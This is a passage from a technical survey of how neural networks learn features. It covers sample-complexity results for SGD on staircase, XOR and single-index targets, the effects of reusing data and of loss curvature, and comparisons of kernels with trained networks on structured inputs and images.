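| x_1 + x_2x_3x_4 | 3 | d² | d³ |
| x_1x_2x_3 | 3 | d² | d³ |

The proof covers Gaussian inputs and targets made of nested products, each containing all the factors of the one before. It applies to a modified training procedure, described in the conditions below.

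In one experiment with ordinary training, a 300-neuron network learned the sum of x_1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, on inputs of ±1 with d = 100 and with both layers training together. The test error fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, whose lengths roughly matched the leaps of 4, 4 and 5. In another such experiment, a five-layer network with Gaussian inputs and d = 500 got stuck on a plateau when the target was H_3(x_1), but not when it was H_1(x_1) + H_3(x_1).

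A network can find the right coordinates and still fit the target poorly. With d = 50 and the target x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, a two-layer network quickly turned its weights toward the right coordinates but had difficulty fitting the products. A deeper network fitted them faster.

Dandi and colleagues extended the staircase idea to Gaussian inputs and a few large steps, each with a new batch of order d samples. At each step, the network can learn every direction in which the target is linear once the directions already learned are held fixed. For x_1 + x_1x_2, it learns x_1 in the first step and x_2 in the second. For x_1 + x_2x_3, it does not learn x_2 or x_3 in any fixed number of steps. This agrees with the table, because at leap 2 each batch multiplies the overlap by a constant factor, so the overlap takes about log d batches to grow from 1/√d to order one. Montanari and Wang (2026),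 in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove a similar limit for gradient descent that reuses one dataset of order d samples.

### XOR, the smallest case

The XOR function of two signs is the simplest target without a linear part. The inputs are vectors of ±1, and the label is y = −x_1x_2, where the learner doesn't know which two of the d coordinates matter. Neither coordinate alone is correlated with the label. Four ReLU neurons represent the function exactly, since

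−x_1x_2 = (|x_1 − x_2| − |x_1 + x_2|)/2

and each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. A kernel needs about d² samples, as for any product of two unknown coordinates.

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns this function from d · polylog(d) samples. The proof covers ordinary minibatch SGD on the logistic loss, with both layers trained at the same time. At first the network's output is small, and many of the neurons evolve almost independently. Only a small fraction of them need to align with the signal, because the weights of those neurons grow in both layers and come to dominate the output. Later, when the output is large, training keeps the learned features in balance.

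Inputs of ±1 make the task easier because none of them lie near the boundary between the classes. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) instead uses Gaussian inputs with the label −sign(x_1x_2), so many inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. The sample count is again d times a power of log d. Neurons with positive second-layer weights turn toward plus or minus (1, −1), and those with negative weights turn toward plus or minus (1, 1). Early in training, each step of size η multiplies a typical neuron's component along its direction by about 1 + 0.25η. At d = 1,000, growth by a factor of √d therefore takes about 14/η steps, each with a new batch of more than d samples.

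The guarantee on the loss is weak because it shrinks only like 1/√(log log d), which is still 0.62 at d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants. A second result is more useful in practice. For any fixed distance from the boundary, the trained network correctly classifies a new input beyond that distance with probability close to 1. The errors in the simulations also lay very close to the boundary.

### Conditions on inputs, starting weights and training

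All these results assume inputs with no preferred direction, either Gaussian or random signs. They differ more in how they train the network.

| Result | Inputs | Training | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous and colleagues | Gaussian for the single-index rates | One neuron | Activation equals the link, m > 0 at the start |
| Damian and colleagues, 2023 | Gaussian | One neuron, smoothed loss | Activation equals the link, m at least 1/√d at the start |
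| Damian and colleagues, 2022 | Gaussian | First layer, then second | Linear part subtracted, starting output zero |
| Abbe and colleagues | ±1 | First layer, then second, in the general positive result | Very wide network, mean-field scaling |
| *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* | Gaussian | First layer, then second | Hidden directions along coordinate axes, weights kept bounded |
| Dandi and colleagues | Gaussian | First layer, then second | New batch at each step |
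| Glasgow | ±1 | Both layers together | New samples at each step |
| Braun and Imaizumi | Gaussian | Both layers together | Small starting weights, new batch at each step |

The 2022 theorem assumes a starting output of zero for convenience, but its proof also works for small random starting outputs. Training one layer at a time is a more substantial simplification. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, the errors stay large while the second layer is frozen, so the first-layer weights, unlike in ordinary training, keep growing after they have aligned with the right coordinates. The proof has to cap them artificially.

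*Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) analyses joint training for a single-index target with an unknown link. The network is infinitely wide, the data are unlimited, and the second layer trains 1/ε times as fast as the first. The paper proves that the network learns the constant part of the link by a time of order ε·log(1/ε) and the linear part by one of order √ε·log(1/ε). For ε = 0.0001 and coefficients of 1, these times are about 0.001 and 0.02.

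The network learns the quadratic part later, on a time scale of at least ε^(1/4), or 0.1 in this example. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had predicted its timing by ignoring the parts already learned, but Gerbelot and Mourrat show that those parts continue to affect the dynamics. A small fraction of the neurons grows strongly to fit the quadratic part, while the others adjust to keep the constant and linear parts fitted.

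The theorem assumes that every Hermite coefficient of the link is positive, so the target always has a linear part. In the limit of infinite d, every neuron's overlap starts at zero and would stay there if the linear coefficient c*_1 were zero.

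## How reused data and curvature reveal hidden directions

The sample counts for one-pass descent assume that every gradient step uses new data. Ordinary training reuses data many times, which changes which directions it can find. For the cubic target (u·x)³ − 3(u·x), one-pass descent needs about d² samples to find u. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two steps on the same batch can find u with a number of samples proportional to d. This disproved a conjecture in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* that reusing data could reduce the number of samples needed for this target only to d^1.5.

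### How a label enters the second gradient

Take one neuron with weight vector w and one training sample (x, y), and suppose the network's output is so small that the error is almost equal to the label. Leaving out the second-layer coefficient, a gradient step of size η changes w to w + η y σ′(w·x) x. The neuron's projection of the same input then becomes

w·x + η‖x‖² y σ′(w·x).

For Gaussian inputs, ‖x‖² is about d, so a step of size c/d shifts the projection by about c·y·σ′(w·x), which does not shrink as d grows. On a different input x′, the shift contains x·x′ instead of ‖x‖², so it is smaller by a factor of about √d and does not depend on the label of x′.

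A second step on the same sample uses the slope of σ at the shifted projection. Expanding that slope in powers of c gives the gradient step the direction

[y σ′ + c y² σ′σ″ + ½c² y³ (σ′)²σ‴ + …] x,

with every derivative taken at the original w·x. The loss is still the squared loss, but the update now contains y² and y³ as well as y.

This matters because a power of the label can have a linear part when the label has none. Let z = u·x and y = z³ − 3z. The average of y·z is zero, which is why the first step finds nothing. The average of y²·z is also zero, because y² is an even function of z. For the cube,

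E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

If the average of (σ′)²σ‴ is not zero, the second step moves w along u. Dandi and colleagues call what happens in the first step "hidden progress". After that step, the weights' overlap with u still vanishes as d grows, but the weights have stored each label along its own input.

The d^1.5 lower bound for correlational queries does not apply when samples are reused, because after one step on a sample, the function that multiplies its label in the next gradient also depends on that label.

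### Two large steps in a wide network

Moniri and Hassani worked out the effect of reusing data in the proportional limit. They take two plain gradient steps on the first layer and keep the second layer fixed at its random initial values. The step sizes are η₁ = N^α₁ and η₂ = N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2.

After the first step, neuron i projects an input to w_i·x + η₁c₁a_i(β·x), where β = Xᵀy/n is the direction that the first step writes into the weights. The second gradient depends on the slope of σ at this shifted point. Expanding the slope in the shift, and replacing each derivative of σ by its Gaussian average, turns the second update into a sum of rank-one terms. In the k-th term, neuron i moves by

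(k+1) c_{k+1} c₁^k η₂ η₁^k a_i^(k+1) β_k, with β_k = (1/n) Σ_j y_j (β·x_j)^k x_j.

The k = 0 term repeats the first step. Each later term has its own direction, built from labels reweighted by powers of β·x_j.

A term changes the spectrum of the weight matrix only if its singular value does not vanish as N grows. The numbers a_i^(k+1) form a vector of length about N^(−k/2), so the singular value is of order N^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)). The number of new directions is therefore

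⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a polynomial activation of degree L, the number cannot exceed L − 1. The table gives some cases, with step sizes for N = 20,000 and constants ignored.

| α₁ | α₂ | η₁ | η₂ | New directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 7 | 52 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 52 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 20 | 52 | 2 |
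| 0.4 | 0.4 | 52 | 52 | 4 |

Swapping the two step sizes changes the count, because only the first step determines how far the projections have moved before the second gradient is computed.

Whether the new directions are related to the target depends on whether the second step reuses the first step's samples. If it does, β·x_j contains the target's linear part at x_j, Gaussian noise of variance (d/n)E[y²], and a term (d/n)y_j from the sample's own label. With a new batch, the label term is absent.

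For the noiseless cubic target with reused data, the inner product of u and β₁ tends to zero, and

u·β₂ → (d/n)² E[z H₃(z)³] = 324 (d/n)².

With a new batch, u·β_k tends to zero for every k. The value 324 (d/n)² can far exceed 1 because β₂ is not rescaled to length 1, so the value is not a cosine. The large labels that raise it also make β₂ long. The value shrinks as n/d grows, since each sample then makes up a smaller part of β. Moniri and Hassani checked the formula with n = 6,000 and d between 600 and 12,000, where it gives values from about 3 to about 1,300. The measured values, averaged over 100 trials at each d, followed the formula closely.

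The larger simulation continues the N = 20,000 run, where the first step on the cubic target produced a useless spike. The activation is tanh, and the second step has size N^0.4, or about 52. The formula gives two new directions, but c₂ = 0 for tanh, so the k = 1 term vanishes and only β₂ remains. Together, β and β₂ should produce two spikes, which matches the number in the weight matrix. When the second step reused the data, the second singular vector aligned with u, while the largest singular value still belonged to β, which is pure noise for this target. When the second step used new samples, neither of the top two singular vectors aligned with u.

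The result for new batches applies to targets that are sums of single-index functions along perpendicular directions. Targets that include products of directions behave differently. For y = x₁ + x₁x₂, the inner product of β₁ with the x₂ axis tends to E[x₂·y·x₁] = 1 even with new data, through the staircase mechanism. The theorems also assume polynomial activations and links, though Moniri and Hassani expect them to hold whenever the Hermite coefficients decay fast enough. The theorems describe the weights but give no formula for the test error after the second layer is refitted.

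### Three ways of using a sample twice

Three papers from 2024 had already established the benefit of reuse in networks far narrower than d.

Dandi and colleagues reuse one batch of order d samples at every step of gradient descent, with a fixed number of neurons, a frozen second layer and weight decay. Two steps are enough to find every direction along which some polynomial of the label has a linear part. The result requires an analytic activation with nonzero average slope and nonzero derivatives of every order at zero. In simulations with d = 5,000 and n = 3d, a single ReLU neuron reached a clear overlap with the direction u of the target H₃(u·x) after two steps on the same batch. With a new batch of the same size at each step, the overlap stayed near zero even though the neuron saw more data.

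Under the same theory, gradient descent with order d samples does not find u in any fixed number of steps when the target is even, such as H₄(u·x). Inputs with projections z and −z have the same label, so any information about the label stored in the weights is even in z, and the expected gradient along u is zero at every step. The simulated neuron did not find u either.

In *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues process one sample at a time and use each sample twice in a row. The algorithm takes a temporary step of size ρ₀/d, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This is the extragradient method. For polynomial single-index targets, it reaches weak recovery with order d samples for targets that are not even, and with about d(log d)² samples for even ones. The proof rescales the weights to length 1 after every step and uses a loss that depends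 only on the product of label and output. One neuron succeeds for about half of the random starting points, so a handful of neurons suffices.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) goes further and bounds the test error. The network learns any polynomial single-index target to a small error. The number of samples it needs is d times a power of log d, with a constant that grows exponentially with the target's degree. The proof uses the fact that every polynomial has some power with information exponent at most 2, and every polynomial that is not even has some power with exponent 1.

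The training procedure draws a new batch for every two steps and changes plain gradient descent in several ways. For example, Lee and colleagues average the new weights with the old ones to control the error from rescaling the weights. In one-pass descent, small steps make this error negligible. Here smaller steps do not help, because the useful signal comes from a high power of the label and shrinks like a high power of the step size η, while the error shrinks only like η². Averaging with a small weight ε multiplies the signal by ε and the error by ε², so it shrinks the error more than the signal.

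| Result | What it reuses | Changes to plain gradient descent | Polynomial target, not even | Even polynomial target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandi and colleagues | The whole batch at every step | Weight decay | Order d, two steps | Not found in any fixed number of steps |
| Arnaboldi and colleagues | Each sample, twice in a row | Temporary step, weights rescaled | Order d | d(log d)² |
| Lee and colleagues | Each batch, twice | Projected, rescaled and averaged steps, special activations | d times a power of log d | d times a power of log d |

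In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on the cubic target, using plain gradient steps of size 1/d. After 16,384 steps on one batch of roughly d samples, the network reached a low test error. One-pass descent in batches of eight did not reach even weak recovery with on the order of d² samples.

Reusing data also reduces the number of samples needed to learn targets with several directions. For x₁ + H₃(x₂), both kinds of training find x₁ with order d samples. One-pass descent then needs about d² samples to find x₂, while the extragradient method of Arnaboldi and colleagues needs only order d. For the product x₁x₂x₃, one-pass descent needs about d² samples and the extragradient method needs about d log d.

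### The generative exponent

Other transformations of the label may do better than powers. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent, which accounts for all transformations. It is the smallest degree k ≥ 1 for which the average of H_k(z) among inputs with label y is nonzero for some y, where z = u·x is the projection. They prove that it equals the smallest information exponent obtainable by applying a fixed function to the labels.

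For the cubic target the exponent is 1. Because z³ − 3z > 2 exactly when z > 2, every sample with a label above 2 has a projection above 2. These are about 2.3% of all samples, and the average of their inputs has a component of length 2.37 along u. With n = 100d, sampling noise adds a perpendicular component of length about 0.66, so the average has an overlap of 0.96 with u. The information exponent of 3 measures only how poorly the untransformed label correlates with the input.

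Polynomial targets have a generative exponent of 2 if they are even and 1 otherwise. The generative exponent can be finite even when the information exponent does not exist. For example, if y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero for every z, so correlating y with functions of the input gives no information about the hidden direction. But the average of y² given z is z², which has information exponent 2.

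Damian and colleagues prove that when the generative exponent k* is 2 or more, two broad classes of algorithms need about d^(k*/2) samples. These are statistical query algorithms, which can query the average of any function of x and y up to an error, and tests based on low-degree polynomials. An algorithm that matches this bound first replaces each label with the average of H_k*(z) given that label, then extracts u from a matrix or vector of weighted inputs. Brute-force search needs only about d/ε² samples to estimate u to within an error of ε, so for k* above 2, there are sample sizes at which the data determine u but these algorithms can't find it efficiently.

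The target z²·exp(−z²) stays hard even if the label is transformed, because its generative exponent is 4, the same as its information exponent. To see why, write t = z², so that y = t·exp(−t). Every positive label below the maximum comes from two values of t, one below 1 and one above. For Gaussian z, the probabilities of these two values given the label are inversely proportional to their distances from 1. For y = 0.3, the values are 0.49 and 1.78, with probabilities of about 60% and 40%. The average of t is therefore exactly 1 for every label, so the average of H₂(z) = z² − 1 is always zero. The averages of the odd-degree Hermite polynomials, including z itself, are zero by symmetry, so the label first gives information about the direction at degree 4.

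At d = 1,000, the lower bound for this target is about a million samples. Lee and colleagues' method needs about d^(k*−1) samples when k* is above 2, or about a billion for this target. Brute-force search would need a few thousand.

Two-valued labels are hard to learn from because any function of a label that is always +1 or −1 equals a constant plus a multiple of the label, so no transformation can lower its exponent. Reusing data therefore helps much more with regression than with binary classification. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that even their extragradient method did not learn sign(x₁x₂x₃) in nearly linear time. When they added H₂(x₁) to this target, the network first found x₁ and then used it to find the other two directions. The method still worked when they replaced H₂(x₁) with H₄(x₁), whereas one-pass descent could not learn x₁ from that target in nearly linear time.

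When the labels contain no noise, algorithms based on lattice reduction, an algebraic technique, beat the lower bound on some targets with periodic links. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that strong label noise can open a large gap between the number of samples that efficient algorithms need and the number that is statistically necessary, even when the generative exponent is favourable.

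### Even targets and the curvature of the loss

An even polynomial has a generative exponent of 2, so order d samples should be about enough to learn its directions, but no fixed number of gradient steps finds them. Montanari and Wang explain how longer training can find them. In their setting, n/d tends to a constant, the number of neurons stays fixed, and gradient descent trains the first layer on the full dataset at every step.

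The target's directions fall into two groups. A direction is "easy" if some function of the label and the other projections has a linear part along it, and gradient descent finds these directions within a fixed number of steps. The remaining directions are "hard", and a fixed number of steps does not find them. For example, if swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the target unchanged, the direction x₁ + x₂ is easy and x₁ − x₂ is hard, because the swap reverses the second direction without changing the label.

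Once the network has found the easy directions, the gradient is small and carries no signal about the hard ones. The remaining signal is in the curvature, described by the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. If the loss curves downward along some direction, a tiny component of the weights along it grows at every step.

The simplest example is a single neuron that starts almost at zero, with an activation that behaves like z² there. The gradient is then negligible and, for the squared loss, the Hessian is proportional to

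−(1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ.

Let the target be y = (u·x)². Recovering u from these labels is called phase retrieval, because squaring removes the sign of u·x. With unlimited data, the curvature is −E[z⁴] = −3 along u and −1 in every perpendicular direction. The weights therefore grow in every direction but fastest along u, and their overlap with u rises from 1/√d to order one in about log d steps. When the number of samples n is only proportional to the dimension d, sampling noise spreads out the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. If n/d is too small, the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue has an overlap with u that vanishes as d grows.

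Montanari and Wang calculate where this change happens for a network that has already trained for some steps. This is difficult because the weights depend on the same samples that appear in the Hessian. They show that this dependence changes the Hessian only by a matrix of fixed rank, which affects the outlier eigenvalues but not the bulk. For wider networks, the Hessian nearly splits into one block per neuron. Each neuron then has its own threshold on n/d, and the network's threshold is the lowest of these.

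They evaluate the thresholds for noiseless phase retrieval with one neuron and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so no single large label dominates the Hessian. The second activation in the table is close to z² for small z.

| Activation | Threshold on n/d at the start | After 10 steps | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.0 |
| 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

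The best algorithm known computes an eigenvector of a weighted covariance matrix of the inputs and needs only n/d above 1/2. The network's Hessian is also such a matrix, a sum of x_i x_iᵀ with weights that depend on the labels. But the network's activation, loss and earlier training steps determine these weights, which are generally not the best ones. When Montanari and Wang started the GELU neuron from the best spectral method's estimate, it needed about a fifth as many samples as from a random start.

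The simulations used d from 1,000 to 4,000, with 60 runs per setting. A run counted as a success if its final overlap with u was at least 0.5. As predicted, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one around n/d = 6 for GELU and around 3.6 for the other activation.

The two phases also produce grokking, in which the training loss falls long before the test loss does. With d = 5,000, a GELU neuron first overfit the training labels while its overlap with u stayed near zero. Later the overlap rose and the test loss dropped. This took about 100 steps at n = 15d and about 300 at n = 10d, because the downward curvature along u weakens as n/d approaches the threshold. At n = 5d, below the threshold, neither happened. At n = 50d, the neuron learned so quickly that there was hardly any gap between the two losses.

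The Hessian's thresholds are proved, but Montanari and Wang support the link from a threshold to successful training only with a heuristic argument and the simulations. The theorem does not establish this link because it describes the weights after a fixed number of steps as n and d grow, while escaping along the downward direction takes about log d steps. They also note that for moderate d the two phases overlap, so a network may find u at a somewhat smaller n/d, while the threshold is still rising.

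### Step size and the frozen second layer

The reuse mechanism depends on the step size, because a sample's own label must noticeably shift its projection before the second gradient is computed. In the wide networks of Moniri and Hassani, each second-layer weight is about 1/√N, so the shift is small unless the first step grows with N. Dandi and colleagues expect infinitesimal steps on a fixed dataset to pick up the same label information over time, but their proof covers only steps of finite size.

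The curvature threshold also depends on the step size. Montanari and Wang tried a grid of step sizes and chose 1.5 for GELU and 0.25 for the other activation, so a poorly tuned network could need more than 6d samples.

None of these theorems covers ordinary training in which both layers change at once. Once the output grows, the second gradient contains powers of the error instead of powers of the label. Montanari and Wang summarise two results from 2025 that extend the theory in other ways. The first is that networks trained one layer at a time can learn many multi-index targets of generative exponent 2 when the number of samples is d times a power of log d. The second is that wide networks in the proportional limit overfit more slowly than they learn features when the target has information exponent 1.

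Training on real data may require less deliberate reuse than training on Gaussian data. Image datasets contain near-duplicates, and two similar images with the same label act much like one image seen twice. Dandi and colleagues therefore expect their multi-pass theory to describe even a single pass over real data. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs, though their informal argument does not.

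## How structured inputs change the comparison between kernels and trained networks

When inputs vary equally in all directions, a kernel needs about d² samples to fit the quadratic part of a target. In photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so most of the variance lies in a small number of directions, the coarse patterns of light and dark. If the label depends on those same directions, a kernel needs far fewer samples than it would with evenly spread inputs. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021) modelled this situation in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* to explain why kernels nearly match neural networks on some image datasets, although networks have a large proven advantage on evenly spread inputs.

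### Spiked covariates and the effective dimension

In the spiked-covariates model, the input consists of d₀ signal coordinates and d − d₀ noise coordinates, in a rotated basis that the learner doesn't know. The target depends only on the signal coordinates. Each noise coordinate has variance 1 and each signal coordinate has variance r², where r is the covariate signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio doesn't depend on noise in the labels.

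The effective dimension is

d_eff = max{d₀, d/r²},

and it replaces d in the earlier kernel thresholds. With n between d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression fits degree ℓ and nothing beyond it.

The quantity d_eff arises because a rotation-invariant kernel weights each direction by its share of the input's squared length. One signal coordinate contributes r² out of a total of r²d₀ + d − d₀, a share of roughly 1/(d₀ + d/r²), which is within a factor of about two of 1/d_eff. The kernel's eigenvalues for degree-ℓ functions of the signal are then about d_eff^(−ℓ), so fitting those functions takes about d_eff^ℓ samples.

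The table uses the sizes from the paper's simulations, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Signal variance r² | d_eff | Samples for the quadratic part | Samples for the cubic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 | 2,097,152 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 64 or more | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

At r² = 64, the signal coordinates carry about half of the total variance, and the kernel does as well as it would on the 16 relevant coordinates alone. Raising r² further does not help. If r stays constant as d grows, it changes only the constants in the thresholds.

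The effective dimension also replaces d in the width thresholds for random features and the tangent model. But each neuron of the tangent model still has d parameters, only about d_eff of which are useful. At r² = 8, random features need about 16,000 parameters to fit the quadratic part, while the tangent model needs about 131,000. On evenly spread inputs, both need the same number.

For a fully trainable network, the width that suffices depends on d₀ but not on r, because the first-layer weights can lie entirely within the signal directions. This theorem concerns what the network can represent and doesn't show that gradient descent finds such weights.

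Ghorbani and colleagues tested the sample counts on a target with parts of degree 2, 3 and 4 and no linear part. They compared a trained network of 4,096 ReLU neurons with kernel regression using the tangent kernel, on up to 100,000 samples. The kernel's error was much larger than the network's and grew quickly as r fell. When they plotted the kernel's error against log n/log d_eff, the curves for different r nearly coincided. The network's error also grew as r fell, though more slowly, and they do not explain this.

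### Adding noise to images

The model predicts that a kernel should lose accuracy when noise destroys the low-dimensional structure of the inputs but keeps the information about the label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added noise only to the fine-detail (high-frequency) components of the training and test images. On the original images, a two-layer network, random features, the tangent model and the corresponding infinite-width kernels had similar accuracy. With added noise, the lazy models and kernels lost accuracy rapidly, while the trained network lost much less.

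In a smaller experiment on 10,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cats, the trained network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the tangent kernel. With noise whose norm was three times that of the image vector, the gap was 4.5 points.

They also ran the reverse test, replacing the coarse components with random noise of the same mean and covariance. This preserves most of the inputs' structure but removes the label information from the high-variance directions. The kernels' performance again deteriorated faster than that of the trained networks, both for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

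Both tests support the idea that kernels do well on images because the label depends on the directions in which the images vary most. They don't show that images follow the model in detail, since the model's structure is linear and Ghorbani and colleagues expect that of real images to be nonlinear.

### Four clusters that a kernel cannot separate

Inputs can have structure that is too weak for a kernel to use. In *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021) drew inputs from four Gaussian clusters. The cluster centres form a square around the origin in two of the d dimensions, with each corner at distance 1 from the origin. Clusters at opposite corners have the same label, as in XOR, so the two classes have the same mean and no linear classifier can separate them.

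Let ρ be the standard deviation of each cluster in every direction. A classifier that knows the centres and picks the nearest one has an error of

½[1 − erf(1/(2ρ))²],

which is 2.5% for ρ² = 0.1. A network of four ReLU neurons, trained with one-pass stochastic gradient descent, came close to this error over the whole range of ρ. Its weight vectors turned toward the four centres.

Random features do better than guessing only if the noise level ρ is below about min(n, N)^(1/4)/√d. With d = 10,000 and 20,000 features, this threshold is 0.12, where the nearest-centre classifier makes almost no errors. For ρ² = 0.1, random features would need about a million samples and a million features. In the proportional limit, random features and the corresponding kernels do no better than guessing at any fixed ρ.

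Random features fail here for the same reason that kernels are limited on a single Gaussian. Each centre shifts a neuron's input by only about 1/√d, and the activation is nearly linear over such a small shift. The four centres therefore still form an XOR pattern after the random features, and a linear second layer can't separate them.

The threshold has the same form as the one for spiked covariates. The inputs have variance ρ² + 1/2 along the square's two directions and ρ² elsewhere, so for small ρ the ratio r² is about 1/(2ρ²) and d_eff is about 2ρ²d. Setting n equal to d_eff² gives ρ proportional to n^(1/4)/√d. If the centres are much farther apart, at a distance of order √d, random features succeed too.

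Refinetti and colleagues state that the network needs only order d samples. Their equations track the overlaps between weights and centres in the limit of large d, starting from a nonzero overlap. The sample count therefore leaves out the time needed to escape a random start, which adds logarithmic factors in Glasgow's theorem for XOR. Their derivation is also not fully rigorous. Adding neurons made runs more likely to reach the best solution but did not lower the final error.

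### Fully connected and convolutional networks on images

Feature learning can even make a network perform worse on unmodified images. Geiger and colleagues compared the feature-learning and kernel regimes on sets of 10,000 images sorted into two classes.

| Network | Images | Regime with the lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST letters, CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
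| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to its 10 main directions of variance | Feature learning, by a little |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | No clear winner |

For the fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, the pattern of results was the same with nine hidden layers as with three. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the error in both regimes, and lazy training still had the lower error.

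*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why learning features can help or hurt. A fully connected ReLU network that learns features ends training with its neurons pointing in a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training samples. This sparsity helps if the target depends on a few directions, but hurts if the target varies smoothly in all of them, because the network then approximates a smooth function with a limited number of kinks.

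A partly heuristic scaling argument predicts that, for smooth random targets on a sphere in d = 5 dimensions, the test error falls as n^(−2.5) for the tangent kernel and as n^(−1.75) with feature learning, where n is the number of training points. The difference appears even for a constant target, because a network without bias terms needs neurons in every direction to represent it. Simulations with a constant target in 2, 3 and 5 dimensions agreed with the argument.

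For images, the relevant smoothness is stability under small deformations, such as slight stretching, which leave an image's class unchanged. Petrini and colleagues measured how much a predictor's output changes under a deformation that moves each pixel by about one position, relative to its change under random noise of the same size. On three image datasets, this ratio was lower for lazy networks than for networks that learn features. They call this a plausible cause of the feature-learning networks' worse performance, but the evidence is a correlation. In convolutional networks, feature learning instead increases stability under deformations, and the paper leaves the reason open.

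### Which network the exponents 1/3 and 1/2 describe

Geiger and colleagues mention learning-curve exponents of 1/3 for lazy training and 1/2 for feature learning, meaning that the test error falls with the number of samples n as n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/2), respectively. These exponents come from a convolutional network trained on MNIST, not from CIFAR-10 or from their fully connected networks, for which lazy training was better.

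The original measurement is in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2020), which used a network with 16 convolutional layers to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of about 0.3 for the tangent kernel at initialization and about 0.5 for feature learning. Ten times more data therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 2 with the kernel and about 3 with feature learning.

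The exponent also depends strongly on the data. According to *Perspective* (2020), fixed Laplace and Gaussian kernels, which resemble the tangent kernel of a fully connected network, have an exponent of about 0.4 on MNIST but about 0.1 on CIFAR-10. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

To explain the gain from feature learning, Paccolat and colleagues studied a simpler problem. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends only on whether the first coordinate lies inside an interval. A two-layer network that starts with a very small output scale increases its weights on that coordinate until they exceed the others by a factor of about √n, where sampling noise stops the ratio from growing further. This has the same effect as shrinking the irrelevant coordinates of the data by about √n, so training creates a covariate signal-to-noise ratio that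 the inputs lack.

The predicted exponent is d/(3d − 2) for lazy training and (2d − 1)/(3d − 2) for feature learning, or 0.36 and 0.68 when d = 10. The formulas describe large n at fixed d, unlike the theorems in which n and d grow together. As a check, Paccolat and colleagues shrank the irrelevant coordinates by hand and trained in the lazy regime. The result closely matched feature learning on the original data.

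If the label depends on several directions and d₋ coordinates are irrelevant, the feature-learning exponent becomes (d + d₋/2)/(3d − 2). For large d and few relevant directions, the lazy and feature-learning exponents approach 1/3 and 1/2, the values that Geiger and colleagues quote. But the derivation covers only two-layer fully connected networks, so the match with a deep convolutional network may be a coincidence.

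### Training time and compute

In the linear model of Bordelon and colleagues, the error falls as a power of training time, and feature learning improves the exponent only if β, which measures how easy the target is for the initial kernel, is below 1. For a ReLU network whose input is a point on a circle and whose target has Fourier coefficients k^(−q), their formula gives β = q − 1/2. Feature learning therefore improves the exponent for q = 1, where β is 0.5, but not for q = 2, where β is 1.5. Networks with nonlinear activations followed these predictions closely.

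The model also predicts how best to split a compute budget, the product of training time and model size. Feature learning makes the loss fall faster with training time but does not change how it depends on model size. If the k-th eigenvalue of the starting kernel falls as k^(−2) and β = 0.5, a thousand times more compute cuts the loss by a factor of 10 in the lazy regime and about 16 with feature learning.

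Bordelon and colleagues tested their predictions on enlarged versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one million and five million images respectively, so that networks could train for a long time without repeating data. The predicted exponent fitted the MNIST runs well. On the CIFAR images, a convolutional network followed the prediction at first but later improved faster, possibly because their model only allows linear combinations of the starting features, whereas a real network can build other features.

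In this model, feature learning never worsens the exponent. This seems to conflict with the results on fully connected networks, but the main analysis uses new samples at every step, while the harm that Petrini and colleagues describe comes from fitting a fixed, finite dataset.

### Kernels that depend on the labels

The lower bounds for kernels in the earlier sections all assume that the kernel is chosen without using the labels. They do not apply to a kernel computed from labelled data, because its space of possible predictors depends on the target. Such a kernel may therefore do as well as the network where a kernel fixed in advance cannot.

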